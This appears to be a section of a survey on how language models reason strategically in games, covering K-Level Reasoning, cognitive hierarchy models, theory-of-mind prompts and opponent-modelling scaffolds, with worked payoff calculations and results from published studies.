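K-Level Reasoning came first in all three games. In the five-player guessing game, it won 65% of its rounds. Several players can win the same round by naming the same number, so evenly matched players can each win more than one round in five. When all five players used K-Level Reasoning, for example, the one being scored won 52% of its rounds.

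The table gives chain of thought an average win rate of 0.42, whereas the paper's main results give 0.32. The seven win rates behind that average come to 0.42, and the paper's cost analysis also gives 0.42. The prediction prompt averaged 0.40, so it did no better than chain of thought, though the 0.32 figure would make it seem eight points better. In the auction it did worse than the plain prompt, which tells the model to analyse its situation carefully but does not ask it to predict the other bids.

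The paper's sample answers suggest one reason. With the prediction prompt, GPT-4 forecast bids of $30, $40, $50 and $60 and then bid $35, explaining that this was above the lowest one. Only the highest bid wins water, so by its own forecast the model would lose. The sample for K-Level Reasoning has the same flaw. The model forecast bids of $30, $30, $40 and $25, then bid $35 "to increase my chances of winning". The recursion improves the forecast but does not check that the final choice is a best response to it.

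K-Level Reasoning also used about four times as many tokens as the prediction prompt. More computation alone does not explain its lead, since Self-Refine used even more tokens and won only 0.37 of rounds. In the Self-Refine sample, the critic's feedback leads the model to raise its guess from a sensible 40 to 56. But only K-Level Reasoning presents the forecast as an expert's, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the effect of that wording separately.

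The lead was smaller in less abstract settings. In the negotiation, it was about five points over chain of thought. Winning that game also can't show whether the winner reasoned more deeply, because in Zhang and Sarkar's simplified version of it, level 2 behaves exactly like level 0. Zhang and colleagues also used SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social situations that GPT-4 grades. GPT-4o's overall score rose from 3.51 with a plain prompt to 3.59 with K-Level Reasoning, but the difference was not statistically significant. Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker open model, gained more, from 2.98 to 3.52.

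The paper's best-known claim is that the method raises GPT-4's strategic depth from 0.25 to 1.89, about the level of financial newspaper readers (1.91). The strategic depth of a first-round guess *g* is the number of steps down from 50 that would produce it, or log(*g* ÷ 50) ÷ log(0.8). The method scored 1.89, from an average guess of 32.79, when set to depth 3. At depth 2, the setting used for the results in the table, it scored 1.18, slightly below ordinary chain of thought at 1.25. The higher win rate at depth 2 therefore probably came mostly from later rounds, when the program could show the model each opponent's earlier choices, rather than from deeper reasoning in the first round.

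### Learning from the opponent's record

Zhang and colleagues argue from theory that a record of past moves helps. They assume that each opponent follows a hidden strategy and that a language model reading the record behaves as if it were applying Bayes' rule. After enough moves, the model in effect assigns nearly all the probability to the opponent's true strategy.

The argument holds only if the opponent's strategy stays fixed. A fixed strategy can still react to events, as in "always repeat the last winning number". But an opponent that is learning, or applying K-Level Reasoning to Alex's past moves, changes its strategy during the game, so its early moves are evidence about a strategy it no longer uses. The model must also assign some probability to the opponent's true strategy at the start, and even then ten rounds may be too few to identify it.

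In the guessing game, the predictions were from the first round more accurate than those made with the prediction prompt, and they became very accurate in the second half. Part of that improvement is due to the game itself, because everyone's numbers fall from round to round, and large errors are unlikely when all the players are choosing numbers below 10.

Matches against simple programs are a better test. When four programs always chose the previous round's target, K-Level Reasoning won 75% of rounds and the next best method won 27%. Zhang and colleagues then added random noise with a variance of 5 to the programs' choices, so that they typically missed the old target by about two. K-Level Reasoning's win rate fell to 18%, no better than that of Self-Refine or the "game expert" prompt. A player who knew the programs' rule would still win the first round almost every time, and probably the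 next few, because the programs choose about 40 in the first round while the target is near 30.

The method's advantage was largest against opponents whose numbers moved in a regular pattern. Against programs whose numbers fell steadily, each at its own pace, its win rate was 74%, compared with 57% for the next best method. Against programs that always named 40, its win rate was 97%, but Self-Refine reached 99%, so a forecast could add little.

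### Choosing the depth

More depth is not always better. Against opponents with a plain prompt, going from depth 2 to depth 3 lowered the guessing-game win rate from 0.82 to 0.77. Against depth-2 opponents, it raised the win rate from 0.52 to 0.60 and survival in the auction from 6.8 to 8.3 rounds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one level above the opponent is best and two may be too many. This makes sense in theory, but the guessing-game results are weak evidence for it. Each win rate comes from about 100 rounds, so differences of 0.05 and 0.08 could easily be chance.

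In the guessing game, a player can also reason well past the necessary number of steps and still win. If four opponents all name 50 and Alex names *x*, the target is 0.8 × (200 + *x*) ÷ 5 = 32 + 0.16*x*. Any whole number from 21 to 49 is closer to the target than 50 is, so Alex could reason three steps ahead instead of one, name 26, and still win. The same guess can lose when the opponents reason different numbers of steps ahead. If they name 50, 40, 40 and 32 and Alex names 26, the target is about 30, and the player who named 32 wins.

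Depth matters more when two players have to coordinate. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road may both swerve to the same side if each expects the other to go straight on. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a game where two language-model agents each choose A or B. Both earn 5 points in a round if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. The agents reasoned at depth 0, 1 or 2. Pairs whose depths differed by one earned the maximum of 75 points, while all other pairs, including two agents at depth 2, averaged between 0 and 22. With only two options, the best response to a best response is the original choice, so an agent at depth 2 behaves much like one at depth 0, and the two choose the same option. The pattern was similar when the agents had to get past each other on a grid. In the easier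 of two layouts, pairs whose depths differed by one took about 6 steps, while the others averaged 23 to 30, with 30 as the cut-off for failure.

Deeper reasoning can even leave everyone worse off. Zhang and colleagues ran their method on the Prisoner's Dilemma ten times for each pair of depths. In every run, two players at depth 1 cooperated, while two at depth 3 betrayed each other. Zhang and colleagues count this as progress towards the Nash equilibrium. With the payoffs used earlier for the two traders, moving from depth 1 to depth 3 would have cut each player's payoff from 3 to 1.

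#### A mixture of depths

K-Level Reasoning, as its formula stands, puts all the opponents exactly one level below the player. Real groups are mixed, and the cognitive hierarchy model allows for this. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume that the share of players who reason *k* steps follows a Poisson distribution:

f(*k*) = e^(−τ) × τ^*k* ÷ *k*!

Here τ is the average number of steps. The ratio of f(*k*) to f(*k* − 1) falls as *k* grows, which fits the idea that working memory limits how many steps people reason. A player at level *k* knows the relative shares of all the lower levels but does not realise that anyone else reasons *k* or more steps. The player therefore believes that the share of players at a lower level *h* is f(*h*) divided by the sum of f(0) to f(*k* − 1).

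With τ = 1.5, levels 0 and 1 occur in the ratio 1 to 1.5. A level-2 player therefore expects 40% of the others to be at level 0, guessing 50 on average, and 60% to be at level 1, guessing 40. The expected average is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 40 = 44, so the level-2 player guesses 0.8 × 44 = 35.2. A level-3 player expects 27.6%, 41.4% and 31.0% of the others to be at levels 0, 1 and 2, which gives an expected average of 41.3 and a guess of 33.0. The table continues the calculation for a group so large that one player's number hardly affects the average.

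| Level | Share of all players | Average this player expects | Guess | Guess if all others are one level below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | – | 50 (on average) | 50 (on average) |
| 1 | 33% | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 25% | 44 | 35.2 | 32 |
| 3 | 13% | 41.3 | 33.0 | 25.6 |
| 4 | 5% | 40.2 | 32.1 | 20.5 |

In a group with these shares, the true average is 39.6 and the winning target is 31.7. The level-3 player in the hierarchy misses the target by 1.3. A player who reasons three steps but assumes everyone else is at level 2 guesses 25.6 and misses by 6.1. As the level rises, the hierarchy's guesses settle near 31.7 instead of falling to 0, because the calculation always includes the shallow players.

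The model's weakness is that τ varies widely between groups of players. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a good general guess, based on nearly 100 games. Their estimates from 24 sets of guessing-game data average 1.6 but range from 0 to 4.9, with 1.0 for company chief executives, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. Even so, the model's forecasts were useful. Camerer and colleagues calculated that, across five sets of games, players who best responded to the forecasts, with τ estimated from other experiments, would have captured between 17% and 71% of the gain available to someone who knew exactly how often the others made each choice. Best responding to the equilibrium forecast would have captured between −4% and 39%.

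The right value of τ may also depend on who the players think they are facing. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports on 72 people who played a three-player guessing game with a fraction of 2/3. When playing against other people, 4.2% of them chose 0, compared with 15.3% against language models. Everyone played against people first, so practice may explain some of the increase. Still, an agent that uses a τ estimated from games between people could overestimate the guesses of people who know they are playing a machine.

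When the opponents are language models, there may be little reason to look many steps ahead. Liu and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to the choices of six language models from 2024 and found that going beyond level 4 barely improved the fit. In the strict level-k version, level 4 fitted most of the language models' choices no better than level 3.

#### Estimating the depth during play

When players meet repeatedly, an agent can estimate the other player's depth of reasoning instead of assuming it. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent simulates three partners, at depths 0, 1 and 2. Each round, it uses each simulated partner to predict the real partner's next move and records which predictions were wrong. One version of the agent relies on the simulated partner with the fewest mistakes. The other, called Hedge, multiplies a simulated partner's weight by e⁻¹ (about 0.37) after each mistake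 and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. After three rounds, a depth that has been wrong every time has a weight of about 0.05, compared with 1 for a depth that has always been right.

The first version suits partners whose depth never changes, and Hedge works better with partners who change. Neither can distinguish between two depths that predict the same moves. This does no harm in the two-option game, because the agent can choose well by predicting the partner's move without knowing the partner's depth.

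### Small models and reasoning models

K-Level Reasoning helped stronger models more. Against the simple programs, it raised the average win rate from 0.13 to 0.18 for Llama 2 7B, from 0.18 to 0.35 for GPT-3.5, and from 0.26 to 0.65 for GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 with the method did better than GPT-4 with a plain prompt (0.29 versus 0.18 in the guessing game, with GPT-4 opponents). But GPT-4 with ordinary chain of thought averaged 0.47 against the same opponents.

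Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi (in *ToM4AI 2026*, collected by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) tested four small versions of the open model Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The models played a game where players guess numbers from 0 to 200 and the target is half the average. In groups of identical models, the two smaller models kept their guesses within a narrow range over five rounds, even with chain of thought. The two larger ones lowered their guesses from round to round, and did so faster with chain of thought.

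The researchers then put one model of each size in a group and had each predict the average, describe every player's goal and predict every player's number before choosing its own. This prompt asks for everything in one answer, so it is closer to the prediction prompt than to K-Level Reasoning. The smallest model often failed to use its forecast, choosing a number above the average it had just predicted even though the target was half the average. The paper concludes that larger models tracked the average better, but its figures do not fully support this. Over the five rounds, the 3-billion model's predictions were off by 14 on average, the 14-billion model's by 19, the 7-billion model's by 22 and the smallest model's by 31.

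Asking a model to predict its opponent's move can also raise its payoff when the predictions are inaccurate. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models played 150 rounds as an employee who chooses to work or shirk. The employer was a program that anticipates the employee's reactions and chooses whether to inspect. A prompt that asked for a prediction before each choice raised GPT-4.1's average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8 points, DeepSeek's from 18.0 to 25.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse. Across the models and the human participants, groups that switched between working and shirking more often earned more, so the prompt may have helped partly by breaking up habits that the program could exploit.

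GPT-5, a reasoning model, earned 26.6 points without the prompt, which was not statistically different from the human score. Sohail and colleagues did not try the prompt on GPT-5 because it already reasons before it answers. They also had it play a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at levels 0, 1 and 2. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to each opponent without being told how deep to go, and it outscored the human participants.

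Newer models also have less need for a separate call at every layer. Three of Zhang and Sarkar's four models from 2026 could usually carry out up to ten steps within a single decision once they had the opponent's level. In many games, they don't have to work through every step. In the guessing game, for example, each level multiplies the previous number by 0.8, so a model can calculate the level-10 number directly.

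Stopping at the right step was harder for Zhang and Sarkar's models. When they had only a record of past moves from an opponent that anticipated nobody, they correctly identified its usual move. They should then have played the best response to that move, but they reasoned several steps further. In the modified money request game, they correctly recognised the opponent that reasoned the most steps ahead, against which the right reply was the lowest request allowed. In 64 of 80 trials they instead made the highest request, which is the choice of a player who anticipates nobody.

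## Prompting a model to track what others know

When the seller of the folding bike chooses a counter-offer, how many steps ahead the buyer thinks is only part of what matters. It matters more that the buyer has mentioned a budget of up to $100, has noticed the latch and does not know the lowest price the owner would take. A theory-of-mind prompt has the model write down what the other player knows, believes and wants, then predict their move before choosing its own.

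### From one sentence to a chain of prompts

The simplest method adds one sentence to the prompt. For example, researchers at Google told models to think step by step about what the other player would do, given what each player knew about the other. A model can respond with a careful analysis or with one vague remark.

A stricter version requires the model to predict the other player's next move and then choose its own move based on that prediction. Both steps can go in one prompt, or a program can get the prediction in a separate call and paste it into the prompt for the choice, as K-Level Reasoning does.

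Neither version explains how to work out a hidden fact. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman, 2023) puts worked examples of this into the prompt. In one game, a player called Bob sees whether the hidden state is hearts or spades and makes a move. The model sees only the move. The worked example calculates what Bob's move would earn him in each state and compares the results to decide which state is more likely. This is a rough substitute for Bayes' rule, because it considers how well the move fits each state but not how common each state is.

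OpenAI's Codex, an early model for writing code, found the best response in all 35 small simultaneous games when its prompt included worked examples, but in only 17 when it was simply told to think step by step. The games had no hidden states, and the prompt specified an opponent who does not anticipate other players' moves. The result therefore shows that the examples improved the model's calculation rather than its understanding of what other players think.

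#### What the opponent thinks of the agent

A poker player also has to consider what the opponent believes about them, which psychologists call a second-order belief. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Suspicion-Agent*, built a scaffold for this around GPT-4. In its basic form, the agent works through four steps:

1. It turns the program's record of the game into plain text.
2. It reviews earlier hands and describes the opponent's habits, such as raising only with strong cards.
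3. It gives each card the opponent might hold a probability, with the total adding up to 100%.
4. It lists several plans, predicts how the opponent would react to each one with each possible card, estimates the chances of winning and picks a plan.

The second-order form also asks the model to take the opponent's viewpoint. The opponent sees the agent's bets but not its card, so the model describes what the opponent has probably concluded about the agent's habits. Guo and colleagues found that a few extra sentences in the prompt were enough to make GPT-4 produce this analysis, though they had expected to need repeated calls.

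Whether a bluff is worth making can depend on what the opponent has noticed about the agent's play. For example, suppose the agent holds a card that would lose to any other, the pot contains 4 chips, and a raise costs 4. The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the opponent's card is weak, and that the opponent folds weak cards 80% of the time and never folds strong ones. A raise then makes the opponent fold with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the bluff earns an average of 0.56 × 4 − 0.44 × 4 = 0.48 chips, which is better than giving up. If the opponent has noticed the agent bluffing a lot and now folds weak cards only 60% of the time, the probability of a fold drops to 0.42 and the same bluff loses an average of 0.64 chips.

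Guo and colleagues tested the agent in Leduc Hold'em, a miniature poker game with six cards. They report that it can outperform NFSP and DMC, two programs that learned by playing, but not CFR+, which approximates a Nash equilibrium. Even a player that understood its opponent perfectly could not profit in the long run against an exact equilibrium strategy.

Second-order beliefs can also do harm when both players hold them, as in the two-option game of Mu and colleagues. The same happened when their agents cooked and delivered onion soup in the video game Overcooked, with a limit of 100 time steps. Pairs with one first-order and one second-order agent took about 50 steps, while two second-order agents took 84.

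### Taking turns

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) ran the most influential test of a prediction prompt in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. They had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models play 144 kinds of two-player, two-option games for ten rounds each. They divided each player's score by the most it could have earned if both players had played in its favour. GPT-4 came first with 0.85 overall. It scored 0.99 in games with an obvious best outcome for both sides, 0.87 in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 0.80 in "biased" games, where the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which.

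The standard biased game has the old-fashioned name Battle of the Sexes. A couple want to spend the evening together, but Row prefers football and Column prefers ballet.

| | Column picks football | Column picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Row picks ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Two players who take turns perfectly earn 8.5 points per round each, or 0.85 of the maximum, so a score of 0.80 in such games is not by itself evidence of a weakness. Akata and colleagues found a weakness when they paired GPT-4 with a program that took turns, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 chose its favourite option in every round, so the two matched only half the time. Over ten rounds, GPT-4 would earn 50 points this way and the program 35, while taking turns would earn each of them 85. Changing the labels, the order of the options or the cover story made no difference. When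 the researchers changed the payoffs so that GPT-4 preferred the other option, it chose that one every time.

GPT-4 could nevertheless predict the program's moves. Akata and colleagues found that its predictions were correct from round 5 onwards when it was playing the game, and from round 3 when it was shown the same game as an outside observer.

They then had GPT-4 predict the other player's move and use that prediction to choose its own, a method they call social chain of thought. With this method, GPT-4 took turns from round 5 onwards. Assuming it chose its favourite in the first four rounds, it would have earned 71 points, up from 50.

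In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a program defected once, even though the program cooperated in every later round. When told in advance that the program would defect only once, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it more points. But when told that other players sometimes make mistakes, it started to cooperate again after a defection.

#### The trial with people

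Akata and colleagues also recruited 195 people to play both games for ten rounds each. The researchers told participants to expect either a human or an artificial partner, but all of them played GPT-4, which was given the prediction prompt for about half of them. After each game, participants guessed whether their partner had been human or artificial.

In the Battle of the Sexes, people earned more with the prompted GPT-4 (a difference of 0.74 on a standardised scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 1.15), and the two sides made the same choice more often (0.33, from 0.15 to 0.51). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly (0.24, from 0.05 to 0.42), but people's scores did not clearly change (0.10, from −0.31 to 0.51). People also mistook the prompted version for a human more often. The paper reports that effect as 0.54 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.42, which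 cannot be right because the interval does not contain the estimate.

The trial shows that the prompt as a whole helped, but not which part of it was responsible. GPT-4 without the prompt had to answer with a single token, and no control group had GPT-4 reason step by step without predicting the other player.

Newer models vary widely in how well they coordinate in the same game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the end of the repeated rounds, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and the large open model Llama 3.1 405B remained mostly uncoordinated.

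### Choosing the same word

In repeated games, a model can learn about its partner from past moves. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, removed that help. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words in random order. They win if they pick the same word, and they get one attempt without communicating. Any of the four words would do, so the players need a Schelling point, an option that stands out to both of them. (The economist Thomas Schelling described how people coordinate in this way.)

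In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what each player knows.

| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | stitches | It relates to both jobs |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon knows of only one job, their own, and the tailor can adapt |
| Neither | bicycle | It relates to neither job, so it does not depend on private information |

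Both players also learn from the prompt who knows what. The Google team combined these three conditions with three prompts: answer directly, think step by step, or think step by step about what the other player will do given what each knows. With ten scenarios, this made 90 games for each of 14 models, which ranged from open models with a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the expected word in nearly all games in which at least one player knew the other's profession, whichever prompt it had. Most other models picked it in fewer than half of the games even when both players knew, and in only 20% to 30% when just one did. When they missed it in games with one knowing player, it was usually because that player didn't account for what the other didn't know.

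The prompt about the other player's knowledge helped most when neither player knew the other's profession. With the two more general prompts, almost every model failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled. With the prompt about knowledge, most models coordinated in 10% to 30% of games, which is only one to three successes in ten games per model. Two players choosing at random would pick the same word in a quarter of games, though they would both pick the expected word in only one game in 16.

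The prompts had less consistent effects in the other conditions. Asking for written reasoning tended to reduce matches on unexpected words and sometimes increased matches on the expected word. Only the most capable models reliably used the extra reasoning to coordinate.

#### Where the reasoning breaks

Suppose only the tailor knows the other player's profession. The tailor should reason as follows:

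1. The surgeon does not know that I am a tailor, so nothing draws them to "fabric" or to the overlap between our jobs.
2. The surgeon knows that I know their profession, so they can expect me to choose a surgical word.
3. "Scalpel" is the most typical surgical word on the list, so I should choose it.

One model in the tailor's position was given the prompt about the other's knowledge. It began by writing "The surgeon knows I'm a tailor", although the prompt had stated the opposite. It then rejected "scalpel" and "stitches" as too medical and chose "fabric" as the most neutral option.

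The model was wrong in the first step about what the surgeon knew, and the word it then chose did not follow even from that mistake. If the surgeon had known about the tailor, the natural word would have been "stitches". Another model in the same position chose the expected word, "scalpel", on the grounds that tailors and surgeons both value precision. That reasoning ignores what the surgeon knows, but a score based only on matching words would count the answer as a success.

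Weaker models often made such contradictions when given the prompt about the other player's knowledge. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open model, consistently reasoned in line with the facts in the prompt. In many failed games, a model described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose badly.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead may be somewhat inflated because it also wrote the scenarios, so whichever word it thought two professions shared was automatically the correct answer. It also graded the reasoning, and Rocca and colleagues have not yet measured how well its grades agree with human ones. They also have not tested people, who might not always agree on "bicycle" either. "Stitches" is the only word on the list linked to two of the others, and two players who both noticed this would win by choosing it, although their match would count as accidental in the analysis.

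### Acting on a prediction

In both GPT-4's failure to take turns and the word games that failed despite correct reasoning, the model could describe the other player but did not use the description. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call predicting another player accurately "literal" theory of mind and responding suitably "functional" theory of mind. They argue that most tests measure only prediction, because their designers assume that anyone who can predict a move will also act on the prediction. That assumption is usually reasonable for people but not for language models.

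Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that always makes the same move. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, so the best reply earns 1 point per round and random play averages 0. The table shows how often each player predicted the program's move, how many fewer points per round than the best reply it would have earned by acting on its predictions, and how many fewer it actually earned.

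| | Correct predictions | Loss if it had acted on them | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Mixtral, step by step | 33.5% | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Mixtral, prediction first | 92.0% | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 predicted the program's moves almost perfectly but played no better than chance. Mixtral also played less well than it predicted, even when it was given its own prediction before choosing. The experiment in this row included a control that the trial with people lacked, ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and it left Mixtral with practically the same loss as the prediction prompt. With the newer Llama 3 70B, a version of the prediction prompt led to a lower loss than step-by-step reasoning in the Battle of the Sexes (1.61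 against 2.48) and a slightly higher loss in rock-paper-scissors (0.26 against 0.21).

The high prediction scores may overstate what the models understood, because a model trained to continue text will follow a long list of "Rock" with another "Rock". When Mixtral had to reason through its prediction, its accuracy fell to one in three, the same as guessing.

Riemer and colleagues avoided this problem by telling Llama 3 the program's actual next move. It still lost 0.24 points per round in rock-paper-scissors, about three times as much as the simple learning program, which started without knowing the payoffs or the opponent. Stressing that it should maximise its reward reduced the loss to 0.15, and also removing the payoff table from the prompt reduced it to 0.10. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble reasoning over long prompts. Llama 3's losses in the Prisoner's Dilemma may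 partly reflect deliberate cooperation. When a model has the right prediction but chooses the wrong reply, a few lines of code that look up the best reply would help, while more questions about the opponent's mind are unlikely to.

By contrast, the DeepSeek model, a smaller model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model R1, played better than it could have by relying on its stated predictions. But it lost 0.91 points per round in rock-paper-scissors against a program that reacted to earlier moves.

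#### The comparison with people

In experiments by Sohail and colleagues, a prediction prompt seemed to close the gap, since every model that received it earned more when playing the employee, who chooses whether to work or shirk. Without the prompt, DeepSeek worked in 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%. With it, they worked in 40% and 47% of rounds, compared with 34% for people.

The paper describes in two ways how a prediction led to a choice. In one, the model predicts and then chooses for itself. In the other, the prediction "was then used to select the corresponding rational choice". If software made that selection, the experiment measured the value of a prediction combined with a fixed rule, and the models never had to act on their beliefs.

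The prompt also had less effect in rock-paper-scissors, where DeepSeek's average score barely changed. But with the prompt, DeepSeek's score fell by 0.12 points for each additional level of reasoning by its opponents, instead of 0.23. People's scores fell by 0.03 per level, while GPT-5's rose by 0.06 without any prompt about the opponent. GPT-5 did better than the human players, but it had an advantage because its prompt listed the last ten rounds, which they had to remember.

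## Predicting opponents from how they behave

An agent that meets the same opponent many times can check its predictions against what the opponent does. This is useful because neither people nor language models reliably play equilibrium strategies. They repeat moves that have just won, favour certain numbers or cooperate out of habit. An agent that spots a habit can earn more than it would by playing an equilibrium strategy, but this is risky because the habit may change.

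### What a habit is worth

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win with rock is worth more than a win with paper or scissors.

| | Column plays rock | Column plays paper | Column plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays rock | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 4, 0 |
| Row plays paper | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Row plays scissors | 0, 4 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

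In equilibrium, each player chooses paper half the time, rock a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time. This mix earns an average of 2 points per round against any opponent.

Suppose the game lasts 20 rounds and Column always plays paper. Row would earn about 40 points by playing the equilibrium mix in every round. If Row instead plays the mix for four rounds while watching Column, then switches to scissors, Row earns about 8 points in the first four rounds and 16 × 3 = 48 in the rest, or 56 in total.

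Now suppose Column changes to rock after round 12. Row has about 32 points at that point and earns nothing from further rounds of scissors. If Row never reacts, its score stays there, which is less than equilibrium play would earn. If Row returns to the equilibrium mix after one bad round, it finishes with about 46.

Compared with equilibrium play, Row gains 1 point by playing scissors when Column plays paper and loses 2 when Column plays rock. Row should therefore play scissors only if paper is more than twice as likely as rock. Column could also play paper on purpose to lure Row into playing scissors. Column loses 1 point per round this way, but gains overall if Row then keeps playing scissors against rock for more than half as many rounds.

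### Testing hypotheses about the opponent

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built a scaffold around GPT-4 that looks for such habits. After each encounter, it goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a record of past encounters, along with the best earlier hypotheses, and writes a new hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, such as "always plays rock".
2. For each of the leading hypotheses, GPT-4 predicts the opponent's next move as if that hypothesis were true.
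3. After the next encounter, a program raises the score of each hypothesis that predicted correctly and lowers the others.
4. Once a hypothesis scores above 0.7, GPT-4 bases its plans on it. Until then, it uses the newest hypothesis.

The scoring rule is

new score = old score + 0.3 × (result − old score)

where the result is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. A hypothesis that starts at 0 scores 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76 after one to four correct predictions, so it passes the threshold on the fourth. One wrong prediction then lowers it to 0.23. Even a perfect score of 1 falls to 0.40 after one mistake, so the agent reacts to a switch at once.

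However, the agent also drops correct hypotheses about slightly unpredictable opponents. If a hypothesis predicts correctly with probability *p*, its score settles around 2*p* − 1, which is above the 0.7 threshold only if *p* is above 0.85. Against an opponent who follows a rule 80% of the time, the right hypothesis's score averages 0.6 and keeps crossing the threshold. Bayes' rule would handle this opponent better, because it allows for occasional exceptions and doesn't discount old evidence. But an agent using it would be slower to notice a switch unless it had already assigned some probability to switching.

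#### Results against programs

Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios from Melting Pot, a collection of multiplayer video games. In one game, two players walk around a map collecting resources that stand for rock, paper and scissors, and then compare what they have collected. Hypothetical Minds earned more than three other GPT-4 scaffolds and two conventionally trained programs in all nine scenarios of this game. Its rewards were near zero or negative while it gathered information and rose sharply around the time a hypothesis passed the threshold.

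In an eight-player version, a player needs to predict each opponent, not just the average one. Suppose two thirds of the others always play rock and one third always play scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Always playing paper averages 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point. A player who knows each opponent's habit can play paper against the first group and rock against the second, and win every time. Cross and colleagues' agent therefore keeps separate hypotheses for each opponent. It came first in six of the eight scenarios, although in one episode the minority group beat it badly.

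The agent did less well in a Prisoner's Dilemma on the same kind of map. It was the best of the GPT-4 scaffolds, but OPRE, a program trained by reinforcement learning, earned more overall. Simple rules such as copying the opponent's last move do well in that game without identifying the opponent. GPT-4 also often walked across the map for resources when some were nearby.

Cross and colleagues tested which parts helped by removing them one at a time in the two-player rock-paper-scissors game. Splitting the reasoning into separate calls worked better than one long prompt, and scoring the hypotheses improved results further. Without scoring, GPT-4 sometimes found the right hypothesis, but not consistently. Whether old hypotheses were kept mattered more than how many. Finding a good hypothesis also saved money, because each decision took eight model calls until a hypothesis passed the threshold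 and two afterwards. All the opponents were programs with fairly simple strategies, and people had written the game rules and the reasoning steps into the prompts.

### Updating beliefs by Bayes' rule

In Hypothetical Minds, a program keeps score, so the model doesn't have to weigh the evidence itself, which models often do badly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry et al., 2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs within a conversation. The models did much better when they could reason at length and run code, coming close to the right answer even on problems with no exact formula. An agent that can write a short program to track its probabilities may therefore need no special training.

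Noisy evidence is a particular problem in games. When Zhang and Sarkar made the record of an opponent's past moves more random, the four models from 2026 chose correctly less often, and their written reasoning no longer matched their moves in depth.

Training can help models update their beliefs. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often use simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option, instead of working out what a particular user wants. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples from an ideal Bayesian assistant, a program that infers a user's preferences from their choices. They conclude that models can learn this way of reasoning from examples and apply it in new domains.

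*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) also trains language models to choose what to find out next. Its Bayesian teacher picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. In a word-guessing game, for example, a good guess is one whose feedback splits the remaining words into many groups of similar size. In one form of the training, the language model writes down its belief before acting, so a person can check whether the two are consistent.

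These tasks are easier than predicting an opponent. A user choosing a product has no reason to mislead the assistant, whereas a buyer in a negotiation may act uninterested to get a lower price.

### How well people and models exploit habits

Zheng and colleagues compared six language models with people from an earlier experiment. The opponents were two programs that each followed a simple rule 80% of the time and played at random after a tie:

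- The win-stay program repeats its move after a win. After a loss, it changes to the move that would beat its last one (for example, from rock to paper).
- The lose-stay program repeats its move after a loss. After a win, it changes to the move that its last one would beat (for example, from rock to scissors).

Each model played three matches of 50 rounds against each program. The table shows the average number of wins minus losses.

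| | Against win-stay | Against lose-stay |
|---|---|---|
| People | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| Average of the six models | +4.5 | −6.4 |
| GPT-4o | +12.3 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| o1 (reasoning) | +5.3 | −6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | +7.0 | −20.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | +6.0 | +0.7 |

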